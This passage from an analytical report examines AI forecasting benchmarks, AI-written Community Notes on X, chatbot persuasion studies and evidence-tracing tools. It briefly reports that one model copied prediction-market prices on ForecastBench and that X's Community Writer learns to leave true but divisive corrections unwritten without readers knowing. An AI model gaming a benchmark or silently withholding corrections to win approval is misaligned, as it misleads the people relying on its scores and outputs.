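The mathematicians' fears come closest to the claim that a society loses the ability to control its direction. The other studies mostly measure effects on individuals, and these should not be assumed to add up to a loss for society, because institutions can limit them. A hospital can require doctors to do some examinations unaided, and a school can choose a chatbot that gives hints. Hospitals can do this partly because they track what doctors find. The Norwegian trial took its figures from a national registry of these findings, but no registry tracks how often legislators notice that a report has misled them.

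A society can also lose its ability to direct its own course while every person in it becomes better informed. Suppose ten members of a finance committee read a misleading report, and each has a 20 per cent chance of noticing the problem. If they judge independently, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will notice. If AI has weakened their skills and lowered each member's chance to 15 per cent, the committee's chance falls to 80 per cent.

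Now suppose all ten committee members stop reading the report and ask the same AI assistant, which detects such problems 60 per cent of the time. Each member's chance of learning of the problem rises from 20 to 60 per cent, so researchers studying individuals would record a large gain. But when the assistant misses a problem, all ten members miss it, so the chance that at least one of them learns of it falls from 89 to 60 per cent. To detect that loss, researchers would have to test whole committees and compare those whose members share one assistant with those whose members use several or none.

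## AI forecasting

When all ten members of a finance committee rely on one AI assistant, their understanding depends on its accuracy. Forecasting is a good way to measure accuracy because events eventually show which forecasts were right. By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human ones on questions whose answers became known within weeks or months. It is much less clear whether they can help with questions about where a country is heading.

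The human standard for forecasting comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the 1980s he began collecting experts' political and economic predictions, and found that the experts did barely better than chance. He later identified a small group of people who forecast unusually well, and called them superforecasters. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) points out that experts and language models are both good at making their reasons sound plausible. A record of their predictions helps show how far to trust those reasons.

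### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters combine a general language model with software that helps it do research. Suppose a committee member asks in January whether the country's largest lender will close a quarter of its small-town branches by the end of June. The software splits this into smaller questions, such as whether the lender has announced closures and when its leases run out. It searches for news on each one and discards anything old or irrelevant. The model then looks for a *base rate*, meaning how often similar things have happened. If large lenders closed that many branches in 3 of the last 60 half-years, it might start with a probability of 5 per cent, then raise it to 15 per cent because this lender has stopped hiring branch managers.

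According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, one of the most accurate systems, built by the company Cassi, collects forecasts from several models, and another model reads their reasoning before giving the final answer. GreeneiBot2, which won a contest for forecasting bots that Metaculus held in spring 2026, runs several research services at once and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. The choice of search service seems to matter little. Eleven bots in that contest used the same model with different search tools, and Metaculus found that chance could explain the differences in their scores.

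A bot can also be very simple. Metaculus gives its own bots a single short prompt, with instructions to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome might come about. The prompt also includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. One of these bots won the contest in early 2025. None reached the top ten in spring 2026, so more elaborate research now seems to help.

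Developers can also train models to forecast. In his 2024 post for Forethought, Finnveden describes a cycle in which one AI model writes questions about the next day's newspaper, another forecasts the answers, and a third reads the paper and grades the forecasts. But the grader's mistakes would become part of the training. If the grader often counted a branch closure as completed when it had only been announced, the forecaster would learn to predict announcements rather than closures.

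### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*, the mean of (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose Anna and Tom each answer three questions for the finance committee.

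| Question | Outcome | Anna's forecast | Anna's squared error | Tom's forecast | Tom's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will food prices fall by September? | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Will the lender close the branches? | No | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Will the legislature renew the subsidy? | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.64 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.097** | | **0.22** |

Tom was closer on two of the three questions, but he lost more from his confident mistake about the subsidy than he gained on the other two.

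Squaring the errors also rewards people for reporting what they believe. If Anna believes an event has probability q and reports p, she can expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only (p − q)² depends on what she reports, and it is smallest when p equals q. If the score used unsquared errors, someone who believed the probability was 70 per cent would do best by reporting 100 per cent.

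The formula also shows why combining forecasts helps. Suppose an event happens after three models gave it 50, 70 and 90 per cent. Their scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The average of their forecasts is 70 per cent, which gets a better score of 0.09. The gain grows as the forecasts differ more, and the maker of one leading open-source bot includes one model because its forecasts tend to differ from the others'. But adding weak forecasters can make the combined forecast worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots almost tied with professional human forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points.

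Good forecasters are also *calibrated*, meaning that events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration alone is not enough. Suppose ten loans out of a hundred default. Someone who gives every loan a 10 per cent chance of default is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09, but is no help in choosing borrowers. Someone who gives a 50 per cent chance to twenty loans, including the ten that default, and zero to the rest is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better score of 0.05.

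Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) warns that language models are unevenly calibrated and often fail to detect when a question is unlike anything in their training data. Base rates help least with such questions, which include some of the most important ones.

### Keeping the answers out of the test

Researchers can get quick results by testing a model on past events, as long as it has not been exposed to the outcomes. They can pick events from after its training ended, but they still have to give it news from before each event, and web pages change. For example, a January article about a lender might be updated in July to mention the closures the model is supposed to predict.

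Finnveden, writing for Forethought, said it was surprisingly hard to keep a forecasting system from finding articles that reveal the answer. In 2024 Halawi, Zhang and colleagues let their system search only a few websites with reliable dates, which cut it off from most of the web. Researchers can also estimate a page's age by looking for it in web archives or asking an AI model. It is safer to date an article too late than too early, because the first error loses a little evidence while the second may let the system read the answer.

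ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks only about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so, as Epoch AI notes, a model cannot have learned the answers in training. But some of its questions come from prediction markets, and a model can copy the market's price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cites the organisers' finding that GPT-4.5, when it could see the market forecasts, submitted the exact market figure on 26 of 122 questions. Copying can produce a decent score, but it would be useless to a finance committee whose questions have no prediction market.

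### Accuracy since 2024

Halawi and colleagues published *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* in 2024, but the best human forecasters kept a clear lead over AI for at least another year. Since 2024, Metaculus has compared a team of leading bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. In the table, a negative score means the professionals did better, and zero would be a tie.

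| Contest | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Almost all of the improvement came between mid-2025 and early 2026. These contests are small, so a near tie leaves some doubt. The spring result rests on 99 questions, and Metaculus put the plausible range at −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals were more accurate on 64 per cent of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Individually, the professionals kept more of their lead. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in spring, and Wilson found that four still did in summer.

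ForecastBench shows a similar change. It scores accuracy as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50 per cent scores 50. In April 2026, according to Good Judgment, superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on questions from prediction markets. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters, and Cassi's system ranked slightly above them on the market questions. In the autumn, Harford reported overall scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI, 62.8 for ordinary people, and a little over 61 for language models without special tuning.

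Anna's three forecasts would also score 68.9. If we ignore ForecastBench's adjustments for question difficulty, they are as accurate as a typical superforecaster's, and closer to guessing than to perfect accuracy.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while AI systems keep improving and answer different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for this, but concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions quickly and without the teamwork that usually makes them more accurate. Despite the company's commercial interest, these are real weaknesses in the comparison. The Metaculus contests avoid most of them because people and bots answer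 the same questions in the same months, and those contests also end in a near tie. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised AI forecasters. If so, a charity that paid for a slightly more accurate forecaster would probably gain a few months at most.

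### Questions about the distant future

The finance committee may most need to know whether the country will still have people in ten years who can assess a loan. ForecastBench includes questions that look up to ten years ahead, but most of those with known answers were about the near future.

Finnveden proposes using forecasts of one to twelve months to test forecasting methods. Researchers could tell some AI systems to reason from historical analogies and others to extend recent trends, check that they did so, and see which were more accurate. They could then favour the better methods in long-range forecasts. Finnveden wants people to be able to understand the lessons. If analogies tend to mislead, an analyst can consider whether that also applies to the next decade. But if a 100,000-word prompt produces good six-month forecasts for reasons nobody understands, the analyst has no way to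 tell whether it would also work for forecasts of the next decade.

Some habits that work well for short forecasts work badly for long ones. Suppose an arrangement has a 3 per cent chance of ending in any half-year. A forecaster who always predicts that it will survive the next six months will be right 97 per cent of the time. One who always predicts that it will survive the next ten years will be right only about 54 per cent of the time.

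Models trained without data on recent history would allow a more direct test. Finnveden would ideally like one model trained on nothing from the last 3 years, and others whose training data stops 30 or even 300 years ago. There isn't enough text from before those earlier dates, so developers would have to add text written by AI. That AI would have been trained on later events, and its text could leak information about them into the training data.

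### What would happen if

Legislators usually want to know what will happen if they act. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the chance that food prices will rise if the legislature renews its subsidy. Alexander reported in November 2026 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and expected it to catch up gradually. The institute is preparing a new test.

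Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a legislature. Suppose good and bad harvests are equally likely. After a bad harvest, the legislature renews a subsidy 90 per cent of the time, and prices have a 70 per cent chance of rising with the subsidy and an 80 per cent chance without it. After a good harvest, it renews the subsidy 20 per cent of the time, and prices have a 10 per cent chance of rising with the subsidy and a 20 per cent chance without it. The subsidy lowers the chance of a rise by 10 percentage points in both cases. Yet the correct conditional forecasts are a 59 per cent chance of a rise if the legislature renews the subsidy and a 27 per cent chance if it doesn't, because renewal is more likely after a bad harvest, when prices are also more likely to rise.

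An AI forecaster could deal with this by making separate forecasts for good and bad harvests. Ten such yes-or-no factors would give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for AI. At least one company tries something like this, though Alexander says nobody has studied how well it works. The forecaster also has to recognise that the harvest matters.

The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations, because researchers can't rerun a real country's history without a particular policy, such as a subsidy. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what the decision caused. The game is much simpler than an economy, but it could show whether AI systems do worse on questions about causes than on ordinary forecasting questions.

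Some forecasting questions have no agreed answer even afterwards, such as whether a legislature is losing control of its economy. Someone has to replace them with questions that events can settle, such as whether the share of loans approved by a person will fall below a tenth by 2030. That share is a proxy, and it would stay high even if bank staff approved every loan without reading the file. In trial runs at Good Judgment, AI systems wrote forecasting questions with ambiguous criteria, relied on data that didn't exist and missed the political context.

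### Forecasts on demand

In February 2026, Forethought sketched a tool for "ambient superforecasting" that would make asking about the future as easy as searching the web. A user would type an ordinary question, and the tool would suggest several precise versions of it, look for base rates and other evidence, forecast each version, and explain how the answers might miss what the user meant. It might also warn the user when its record on a subject is poor. Forethought thinks a basic version is already possible, and that even a mediocre forecaster would improve on intuition and pundits if people found it easy to use.

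Forethought also imagines a tool for exploring what might happen after a decision. AI models would play the people and organisations involved, and another model would act as a "game master" that judges the results. After hundreds of runs, the finance committee could see which events most often led lenders to leave small towns. But a coherent scenario may still be unlikely. Nobody can fully check a scenario about 2030 until then, and any bias in the game master would affect every run.

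Another sketch describes software that investigates current events. A committee member could click on a lender's statement and see what the lender stood to gain from it. The software would use public sources such as financial disclosures. Forethought concedes that the most useful facts are often private, and that companies would become more careful about what they reveal once such tools were common.

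According to the sketches, people can hardly notice or stop gradual disempowerment without better awareness. But the same tools might help whoever can pay for the most computing power. A large lender, for example, could then predict the legislature better than the legislature could predict it. Forethought recognises this danger, but its best guess is that the tools would do more good than harm, especially if many people have them.

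### Forecasts of AI itself

Finnveden hopes that better-calibrated beliefs about AI will help leaders avoid a takeover. Forecasters have been unusually poor at predicting AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

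Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, but some of his predictions were far too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematics problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Prize Problems in September 2026.

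AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem that year at only 5 per cent. One miss on an unlikely event proves little, but this one fits a pattern of errors in the same direction. Part of the cause may be a habit of favouring the status quo, which works well in fields that change slowly. Metaculus instructs its bots to favour it in their prompt.

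Most forecasters, however, correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and those effects matter more to gradual disempowerment than a mathematics score does. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, overestimated the speed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted. They later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

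Many of the forecasts that were too low also share a cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Because these misses come from one wrong guess about the trend, they are weaker evidence of bad judgement than the same number of unrelated misses would be.

Superforecasters are a doubtful standard for the questions that matter most to gradual loss of human control. An AI system can match them on elections and share prices and still underestimate how quickly AI will take over lending. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. A better test would compare AI forecasters with specialists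 in each field and with simple rules such as extending the current trend.

### From forecast to decision

Some people already stake money on AI forecasts. Alexander writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the founder of a forecasting company told him his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder reported beating the stock market by 25 per cent, though this could have been luck. Both accounts come from the founders themselves, but they at least describe forecasts that led directly to decisions.

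Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that a single probability has never been much use to people who have to choose a policy and defend it in public, such as members of a finance committee. Unlike a trader, who can profit from a probability without knowing the reasons behind it, they need to know why something is likely, what would change that, and what their other options are. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, and he thinks AI can meet this need because it can answer follow-up questions quickly. He writes that it can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's system has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

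Harford worries that people who receive a finished forecast miss the benefits of producing one. Tetlock and his colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised, perhaps because good forecasting requires an open mind. Planning exercises also bring experts and officials together to think through what might go wrong. A committee that just asked an AI system for a forecast would get neither benefit, and its members would have less practice at judging whether the forecast was reasonable.

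Politicians may be slow to use AI forecasts. Alexander thinks it will be easier to persuade people in AI safety, who could use them to decide which policies to support and which projects to fund. A funder or ministry could check whether a forecast changed what its staff did by having them write down their plans before seeing it, then comparing those plans with what they did afterwards.

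## AI fact-checking and evidence tracing

Before a finance committee can use a forecast of food prices, its members need to know whether the claims they already hear about food prices are true. The largest public test of AI fact-checking is on the social network X. AI systems there write corrections to misleading posts, and X shows a correction only if human volunteers who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The results are therefore directly relevant to whether AI tools can improve shared understanding.

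### How Community Notes chooses a correction

X, then called Twitter, began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system chooses notes by agreement across political divides. This is a form of *bridging*, which organisers of group discussions also use to find statements that opposing sides accept.

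The algorithm counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. As *Community Notes by X* explains, it then models each rating as the sum of four terms:

predicted rating = μ + user intercept + note intercept + (user factor × note factor)

The term μ is the same for every rating. The user intercept is higher for raters who tend to rate notes generously. The two factors, one for the rater and one for the note, represent viewpoint. The algorithm isn't told how raters vote, so it infers each rater's factor from past ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that this factor closely follows political ideology in practice. If a rater and a note lean the same way, the product of their factors is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The note intercept is the approval that generosity and viewpoint don't explain.

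X shows a note if its intercept is high enough. The threshold was 0.40 when the developers described the algorithm in 2022, and X has since added conditions.

Suppose a minister posts that the subsidy has cut food prices by 4 per cent. One volunteer writes Note A, accusing the minister of lying to protect his friends. Another writes Note B, pointing out that the food index leaves out delivery charges and linking to the statistics office. A hundred people of average generosity rate each note. Let μ be 0.40, and let the user factor be +1 for the government's opponents and −1 for its supporters.

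| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents' average rating | 1.00 (90 people) | 0.85 (50 people) |
| Supporters' average rating | 0.00 (10 people) | 0.85 (50 people) |
| Average of all ratings | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Note factor | 0.50 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Passes a threshold of 0.40? | No | Yes |

For Note A, the model predicts 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 1 for an opponent and 0.40 + 0.10 − 0.50 = 0 for a supporter. Viewpoint explains almost all of the note's support, so its intercept is low, although a simple vote would have chosen it. The real algorithm also pulls every intercept towards zero, which lowers the score of a note with few ratings even if they are all favourable. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

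Bridging measures agreement as a proxy for truth, so a note that repeats a mistake both sides share can be shown, and a correct note that one side dislikes can stay hidden. The notes that appear seem fairly accurate, at least on subjects with good public evidence. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were judged entirely accurate.

Organised groups can also try to suppress a note by rating it unhelpful. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose owner asked them to do this to a note on one of his own posts. X had begun showing the note about three hours after the post, and about a day later it had lost its helpful status. Researchers found at least twenty other such appeals by that channel and another one.

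### Effects on sharing, and the delay

The evidence is mixed on whether Community Notes reduce the spread of the posts they appear on. Miller and colleagues cite one outside study in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. In another, notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62 per cent on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. But *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites a later analysis, by some of the same researchers, that found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

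These results can be consistent if notes work well where they appear but appear too late or too rarely. For example, if 80 per cent of a post's sharing happens before its note arrives, a note that cuts later sharing by 46 per cent prevents only about 9 per cent of the total.

Most Community Notes on X never appear. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed only 8.9 per cent of the notes that people wrote, and 79.5 per cent were still waiting for more ratings. Notes that received a verdict got it a median of about six hours after they were written, and one in ten took almost two days. After critics complained about the delays, X began piloting a new scoring method in November 2025, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

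### AI joins the volunteers

X admitted the first AI note writer on 2 September 2025. Anyone can now build one, using an X account with a verified email address and phone number. The AI must first produce 50 trial notes. At least 95 per cent of them need working links, and a classifier must rate at least 98 per cent as free of harassment and abuse. Another model, trained on past ratings, predicts whether raters will find each note relevant and free of opinion, and no more than 30 per cent of the notes may score below the level that 95 per cent of successful notes reach. Miller and colleagues report that 65 accounts started this process and 32 went on to publish notes. Only five failed the check for relevance and opinion, and most of the others that dropped out didn't finish or never published.

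A daily limit probably does more to keep out bad writers. X scores each AI writer by taking the share of its recent notes that X showed and subtracting the share that raters rejected. A writer with 200 recent notes, of which X showed 30 and raters rejected 10, scores 10 per cent and can publish 50 notes a day. At 20 per cent the limit rises to 500. If raters rejected eight of the last ten notes that received a verdict, the limit falls to two.

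Only people can rate notes, and every AI note carries a label. AI writers have to choose from lists of posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether the post is true. This delays them. In June 2026, the median post was about three hours old when it entered the longest list and about ten hours old when it entered the shortest.

AI soon wrote a large share of the notes that users saw on X. The Columbia Journalism Review counted eight early AI accounts that together wrote 5 to 10 per cent of visible notes each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of them, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. In June the Community Writer, an AI writer run by X's own team, wrote 52 per cent of visible notes by itself. By September 2026, X was showing 86 per cent more notes a day than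 a year earlier. Much of this was new coverage, since people had written no notes, not even rejected ones, on 42 per cent of the posts with a visible note in June.

### Are the AI notes better?

The R Street Institute found that X showed 18.0 per cent of AI-written notes, twice the rate for human-written ones. Among notes that received a verdict, raters approved 88.8 per cent of the AI notes and 68.5 per cent of the human ones. But AI writers and people mostly wrote about different posts, and the AI writers worked from lists that users had already drawn up.

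For a closer comparison, Li and Bakker built an AI writer that published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, and compared them with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts. This time more of the human notes were shown, 18 per cent against 13 per cent of the AI notes. But on posts that had both kinds, two-thirds of the human notes came first, so they had more time to collect ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores, 0.21 against 0.18.

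Individual raters also scored the AI notes higher than the human ones, but the margin varied with their politics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was about 0.10 among centrist and left-leaning raters and about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. The AI notes were therefore at least as acceptable as human ones across the political spectrum, but they did not close the gap between left- and right-leaning raters.

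The most common fault of the AI notes was that they were unnecessary. In both studies, raters explaining why they disliked a note chose "not needed" more often for AI notes than for human ones. The AI writers took jokes literally, for example by correcting the origin of a character in a meme. X's rules may encourage this, because an AI writer can only submit notes on posts that it classifies as misleading.

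Having people and AI write notes together has not worked well so far. In February 2026 X introduced notes that Grok drafts and then revises as volunteers suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the revisions made the notes more helpful. But only 1.8 per cent of them reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 per cent of ordinary AI notes and 9.0 per cent of human ones. They attracted a median of five raters, half the number a note normally needs to appear, and most people who rated an early version didn't come back to rate the next. About three-quarters of these notes were on posts where nobody had proposed any other note, so the posts may also have been harder cases.

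AI can write as many notes as X allows, but volunteer raters, who are in short supply, still have to read each one. To save their time, the Community Writer predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note and skips most of the others. It also deletes its own notes if the early ratings are bad, sometimes after only three ratings. In June it produced 52 per cent of visible notes using 22 per cent of all ratings.

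X's developers trained part of the Community Writer on notes that raters had found helpful, so it learns to win approval. Bridging requires that approval to come from raters who usually disagree, which makes it a better target than the approval of one side, or of a single user who wants to hear that he is right. But the system also learns which notes are unlikely to win approval. If a true correction would divide the raters, the system does best by not writing a note, and readers can't tell that it skipped the post.

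None of these studies asked independent fact-checkers whether the AI notes were true. Li and Bakker found that their AI cited sources with somewhat better reputations than people did. But among raters with complaints, 24 per cent marked the AI notes as incorrect, compared with 23 per cent for the human notes. The evidence therefore shows that AI can write corrections that people with different politics accept, and can write many more of them than volunteers would alone. There is less evidence on whether those corrections are more accurate than human ones.

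### Changing a believer's mind

A chatbot can respond to a person's specific reasons for a false belief, whereas a note gives every reader the same text. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which *Science* published in 2024. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Some then discussed that evidence with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, while others talked with it about something unrelated. The discussions reduced belief in the theory by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

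In follow-up experiments, the same researchers found that the effect largely disappeared when they told the model to argue without facts and evidence. This is encouraging because it suggests people were responding to the content, not just to a fluent or friendly machine.

The change was still modest. Someone who began 80 per cent confident in a theory would end at about 64 per cent. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, and a committed believer may never start such a conversation. Famous conspiracy theories are also an easy case because people have spent years collecting public evidence against them. A chatbot would have much less evidence to draw on if a voter asked whether last spring's subsidy had lowered food prices. AI can also argue people into false beliefs, so its effect depends heavily on who writes its instructions.

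### Forethought's five tools

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes "community notes for everything", one of five tools for collective epistemics, which would add context to misleading material anywhere on the internet. *Hackathon categories*, a set of project ideas for developers, suggests an AI system that would search for relevant information, judge its reliability, and then ask several simulated readers with different biases to vote on which note to show. This would avoid the shortage of raters, but the choice of note would rest on a model's guess about what people would agree on, without approval from real people.

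Rhetoric highlighting would mark sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent the work they cite. It could catch problems that an ordinary fact-check misses. If a minister said that food prices fell "after our historic subsidy", every word might be true, but the tool would flag that the sentence implies the subsidy lowered prices without giving evidence that it did.

Reliability tracking would show how often a person's or an organisation's past statements on a subject had proved accurate, with a warning if the record was bad. To produce a fair record, someone would have to decide which statements to count. A cautious official who says little of substance could easily score better than an economist who makes many useful predictions and gets some wrong.

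Forethought's proposed "epistemic virtue evals" would test AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation. For example, a tester could ask a system the same question several times with different hints about the user's opinion, and another model could score how much the answers changed. The project ideas also include a unit called the "microlie", on a scale where a blatant falsehood would count as one lie and a slightly misleading sentence as a small fraction of one. Provenance tracing, the fifth tool, would let a reader see at once where a claim came from and how strong the evidence for it was.

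### Would honesty pay?

Forethought hopes these tools would change what people say as well as what they believe. It writes in its newsletter that if it becomes easier to see who is trustworthy, "we might end up in an equilibrium which rewards honesty". An equilibrium is a stable situation in which nobody gains by being the only one to change their behaviour.

Suppose a lender can win 6 points of public support with an honest statement about its branches. A misleading statement wins 10 points if nobody corrects it in time, but only 2 if somebody does. If the chance of a timely correction is 10 per cent, the misleading statement wins 9.2 points on average, more than the honest one. Honesty becomes the better choice only when that chance passes 50 per cent. Fact-checking tools might therefore do little to encourage honesty until they cover a large share of what people read, and then make a difference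 fairly quickly.

So far, corrections on X don't seem to make people more honest. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared people whose posts had received a visible note with those whose posts had received only a proposed one, using posts from October 2022 to June 2024, and found no detectable reduction in later misleading posts. Losing followers would be another penalty, but *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found that followers stay loyal to users who receive a note.

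These findings count against the idea that correcting single posts will change how people behave. They are weaker evidence about reliability tracking, which would penalise speakers for a bad record. Such a record might matter a lot to a company that needs investors, but hardly at all to a politician whose supporters distrust whoever keeps it. In Davidson's scenario of gradual disempowerment, most people ignore rigorous studies showing that their AI misleads them, and they could ignore a reliability score just as easily.

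Also, the tools can affect incentives only if people have them. *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Sourbut, 2026) presented the sketches on a forum, where a commenter called mako yass replied that the real problem was distribution. He said that several teams had already built ways to annotate any web page, but that people rarely install browser extensions. He then found, to his surprise, that about 30 per cent of internet users have an ad blocker. Another commenter suggested building the tools into AI assistants, which people already use. That would solve much of the distribution problem, but it would also give the companies behind the assistants a good deal of influence over which corrections people see.

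### Following a claim to its source

Provenance tracing is the tool closest to what the finance committee needs. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which funds work in this area, divides the job into three layers: collecting the sources, recording how they relate to one another, and judging what to believe. Suppose a committee member reads in a newspaper that the subsidy lowered food prices by 4 per cent, and she clicks on the sentence.

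The tracer first splits the newspaper's sentence into two claims, that food prices fell by 4 per cent and that the subsidy caused the fall. It then looks for the origin of each. The newspaper took the sentence from the minister's post, the minister took it from the committee's own Monday summary, and the summary used the official food index. The tracer also finds two other newspapers and a television report with the same figure.

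Next it records which source depends on which. All four news reports lead back to the same index, so they count as one piece of evidence. The tracer also compares the wording at each step. The summary's wording was that prices had fallen "since the subsidy began". The minister changed this to "because of the subsidy" and the newspapers copied him, but none of them added evidence about the cause.

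Then the tracer assesses the claims. The 4 per cent figure matches the index, but the index leaves out delivery. If a typical basket cost 100 in March and 96 in September, while delivery rose from 5 to 8, a household's total bill fell from 105 to 104, or by about 1 per cent. The tracer reports that it has found no study on the claim about the cause. It lists evidence that would help to test this claim, such as prices in a neighbouring region without the subsidy, or the sellers' own records of why they changed their prices.

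None of these steps requires much brilliance. FLF argues that careful investigations are rare mainly because they take so much time and diligence, which AI can supply cheaply. A tracer can still make mistakes, such as treating two reports as independent when both rely on the same unnamed official, or misreading a cautious sentence as a confident one. But its mistakes are easier to find than those in an ordinary summary, because the member can open each source and check the link.

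### Viruses, black holes and eggs

In 2026 FLF held a competition for the best ways to build such maps of evidence with AI. It set aside about $200,000, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000, and took entries until 19 July. It supplied three test cases but planned to judge entries on others too, so that a method that worked only on those three would not win.

The hardest case was the origin of COVID-19. In early 2024 two men debated it for more than 15 hours with $100,000 at stake, and both judges decided that the virus had passed naturally from animals to people. Yet six analyses of the same evidence, all using the standard rules of probability, gave answers that spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Smaller disagreements can add up to gaps that large. If two analysts differ by a factor of 200 on how strongly each of ten facts favours one theory, and multiply the results, their final odds differ by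 a factor of about 10²³. A good map would show where the analysts disagreed and whether some of the ten facts were the same fact counted twice.

Another case was whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. Physicists consider this settled, so the task was to show an outsider what their confidence is based on and which parts of the argument are weakest. The remaining case was whether eggs are good for people. Much of the work here is finding the right question, because the answer may depend on who is eating the eggs, how many they eat, and what they would eat instead.

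On 1 October FLF announced that it had awarded more than $200,000 in prizes, which shows that its judges found some of the entries useful. A stronger test would be to give one group a map and another an ordinary AI research report, then compare how accurately they answered questions about the evidence. For the finance committee, it would also matter whether members of rival parties ended up with the same understanding of where they disagreed.

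### Evidence that people keep secret

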